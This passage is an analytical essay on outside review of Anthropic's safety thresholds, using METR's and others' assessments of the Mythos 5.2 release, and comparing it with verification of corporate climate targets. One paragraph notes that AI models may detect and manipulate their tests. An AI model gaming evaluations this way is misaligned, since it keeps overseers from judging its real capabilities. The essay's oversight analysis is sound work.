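Anthropic is also working towards regular outside reviews of its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months to explain the dangers of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. The reviewers would see a nearly complete version and have 30 days to publish comments on its reasoning, the risks and whether the redactions were reasonable. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, must approve the reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in the company.

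These rules are stricter than the SBTi's about who chooses the reviewer, since the SBTi lets a company hire its own assurance firm. But the review is compulsory only when a report leaves out important information and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The trust can request a review at other times.

Several organisations have already carried out narrower reviews. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September to assess whether it would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. METR (2026) states that it did not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, assesses how transparent and verifiable that earlier system card was, but does not evaluate the models. SecureBio,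 a biosecurity non-profit, has published a report on one of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

| Check | Adequacy | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developer assesses itself, and the Commission can challenge it | Same |
| SB 53 | Left to the developer | State can seek penalties |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Left to the developer | State can seek penalties |
| Anthropic's yearly compliance review | Not covered | Outsider checks the main procedures |
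| Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Outsider comments on the reasoning and the risks | Covered only in part |
| METR's test of Opus 5.5 | Evidence about one kind of capability | Not covered |
| Simula's analysis | Not covered | Quality of reporting only |

### Who decided that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold?

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed CB-2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

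Anthropic wrote the threshold itself. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, less than six months before the release, saying this was "to better track the threat model of concern". Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the revision.

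Anthropic also organises most of the tests. It ran most evaluations of Mythos 5.1, the previous version, in-house, but outsiders contributed substantially to the biology ones. Panels of experts tried to plan attacks with the model's help and rated how useful it was. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, worked with Anthropic on two automated tests. In a separate exercise, five biologists each worked with an AI specialist on a way to protect crops from an engineered disease, and independent experts graded the results.

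The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results of a similar exercise from the Mythos 5.2 system card. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished their task in 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in another. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

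The estimated time saved rose by almost 80% compared with a model released seven weeks earlier, but the plans remained mostly unworkable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model is probably below the threshold, but asks what higher number would have crossed it. Anthropic admits in its policy that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations it will use to decide this.

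Anthropic's previous judgements had a similar form. It found that Mythos 5.1 was modestly better than earlier models but still had weaknesses that ruled out CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still has several of those weaknesses. Each judgement looks reasonable, but a series of modest gains can eventually cross a threshold without any one of them looking decisive. Mowshowitz also doubts that this method will catch a sudden change in advance.

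Few outsiders could dispute the result with full information. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.2 before its release, but only for AI research. METR was unpaid and drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final version. SecureBio's report concerned an earlier Risk Report, not the decision to release this model. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and anyone can criticise the system card, but the Responsible Scaling Officer approves the release.

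Outside review would not have been compulsory even if Mythos 5.2 had been found to cross CB-2, because that requirement depends on the threshold for AI research. The finding might not have changed the safeguards much either, since Anthropic had already applied expanded biology safeguards to Mythos 5.1, which it placed below CB-2, and its plan for CB-2 consists mainly of wider protections. Applying safeguards early is cautious and reduces the harm from a mistaken judgement, but it also means that CB-2 currently serves more to classify models than to prevent their release.

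An outsider can make a company's judgement easier to challenge, as Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows. One way for a model to cross this threshold is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. Shortly before the release, METR published an assessment based on extensive internal information from Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected. The estimate doesn't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic defines the threshold by overall progress in AI capabilities, which may not double when researchers' productivity does. But readers can at least compare an outsider's estimate with the company's rule.

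### Where the comparison with emissions fails

Capability tests have no common unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide, which is the same in every factory. When three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third scored it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. No verifier could apply the EU's 2% error threshold for emissions to ratings like these.

There is also no shared pathway for AI thresholds, such as a schedule of how much help with biology a model may safely give in 2027. A reviewer therefore has to judge an argument for the threshold, which is slower than comparing two numbers and leaves more room for honest disagreement.

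Unlike emissions, AI models can also react to being measured. Anthropic warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. Some also refuse dangerous requests, which can make them look less capable than they are, so Anthropic ran much of its biology testing of Mythos 5.1 on an earlier version without those safeguards. An outsider would have to check which version the developer tested and how hard the testers tried.

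A climate target applies from the day a company sets it, whereas a safety threshold requires nothing new until a model reaches it. A developer whose models are too weak to be dangerous can therefore have a perfect record without having kept a difficult promise. The developer also usually decides whether a model has reached the threshold, while a company with a 2030 climate target can't dispute when the deadline arrives. Anthropic has partly dealt with this problem for CB-1 by applying the safeguards without being certain that its models had crossed the threshold.

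Partial success also helps less with safety thresholds than with climate targets. A company that delivers half of its promised emissions cut still helps the climate. But a developer that puts safeguards on nine of its ten models above a threshold provides less than 90% of the protection, because anyone who wants to misuse a model will choose the tenth. An industry-wide success rate would therefore be a poor measure of safety.

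Secrecy is also easier to justify for AI developers than for companies reporting emissions. A retailer that hides its emissions data is mostly protecting itself, while detailed results from testing whether a model can help build a weapon could help someone build one. Developers can't simply publish these results for the public to check, so a trusted reviewer with access to them matters more than it does for emissions.

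A reviewer can check an AI developer's promised tests and safeguards on the day of release, instead of waiting years for a target date as with corporate climate targets. But developers can release new models before a review is finished. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. A reviewer who took 30 days to check Mythos 5.1 would have finished after Opus 5.5 was released.

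### Which lessons survive?

The conclusions below are the author's inferences from the comparison, and the works cited above don't establish them.

Reviewers should state exactly what they checked. Readers of Shein's 1.5°C label could easily think it covered the whole company, and readers of a system card could just as easily mistake METR's involvement for approval of the biology results. METR's plain statement that it wasn't verifying compliance with a threshold is a good model. A developer could go further and list, for each threshold, which outsiders saw the unpublished evidence, or state that none did.

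Developers should also decide before testing what result would change their minds. The SBTi has yet to publish its minimum for progress, and Anthropic hasn't said what score would mean a model had crossed CB-2. The field changes so fast that it is reasonable not to fix a score for five years, but Anthropic could give a reviewer a confidential prediction before each round of tests. It might say, for example, that two teams scoring above 6 out of 10 for feasibility would be strong evidence of a crossing. Anthropic could still depart from the prediction but would have to explain why.

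When a developer changes a threshold, it should judge the next model against both the old and new thresholds. Otherwise a later success can look better than it was, as can happen when companies weaken their climate targets. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. It publishes the changes and keeps old versions online, but readers still have to work out whether a model would have crossed the earlier threshold.

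Enforcing thresholds without judging whether they are adequate could make them worse. Like a sustainability-linked bond, SB 53 gives a company a reason to make weaker or vaguer promises. There is little evidence so far that developers have done this. Anthropic loosened its commitments eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but the person who led the rewrite had been pushing for it for about a year, and Anthropic gives a different reason for the change. Still, only someone who judges adequacy can counter the incentive.

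Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether that case is adequate. This would be a much stronger form of delegation than the SBTi's approval of targets, especially if the third party could delay a release. It would also require reviewers who can work quickly and understand both biology and AI, and there may not be many of them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could already take a smaller step, without any new law or change to Anthropic's policy, by asking for an outside review of the biology section of the next Risk Report.
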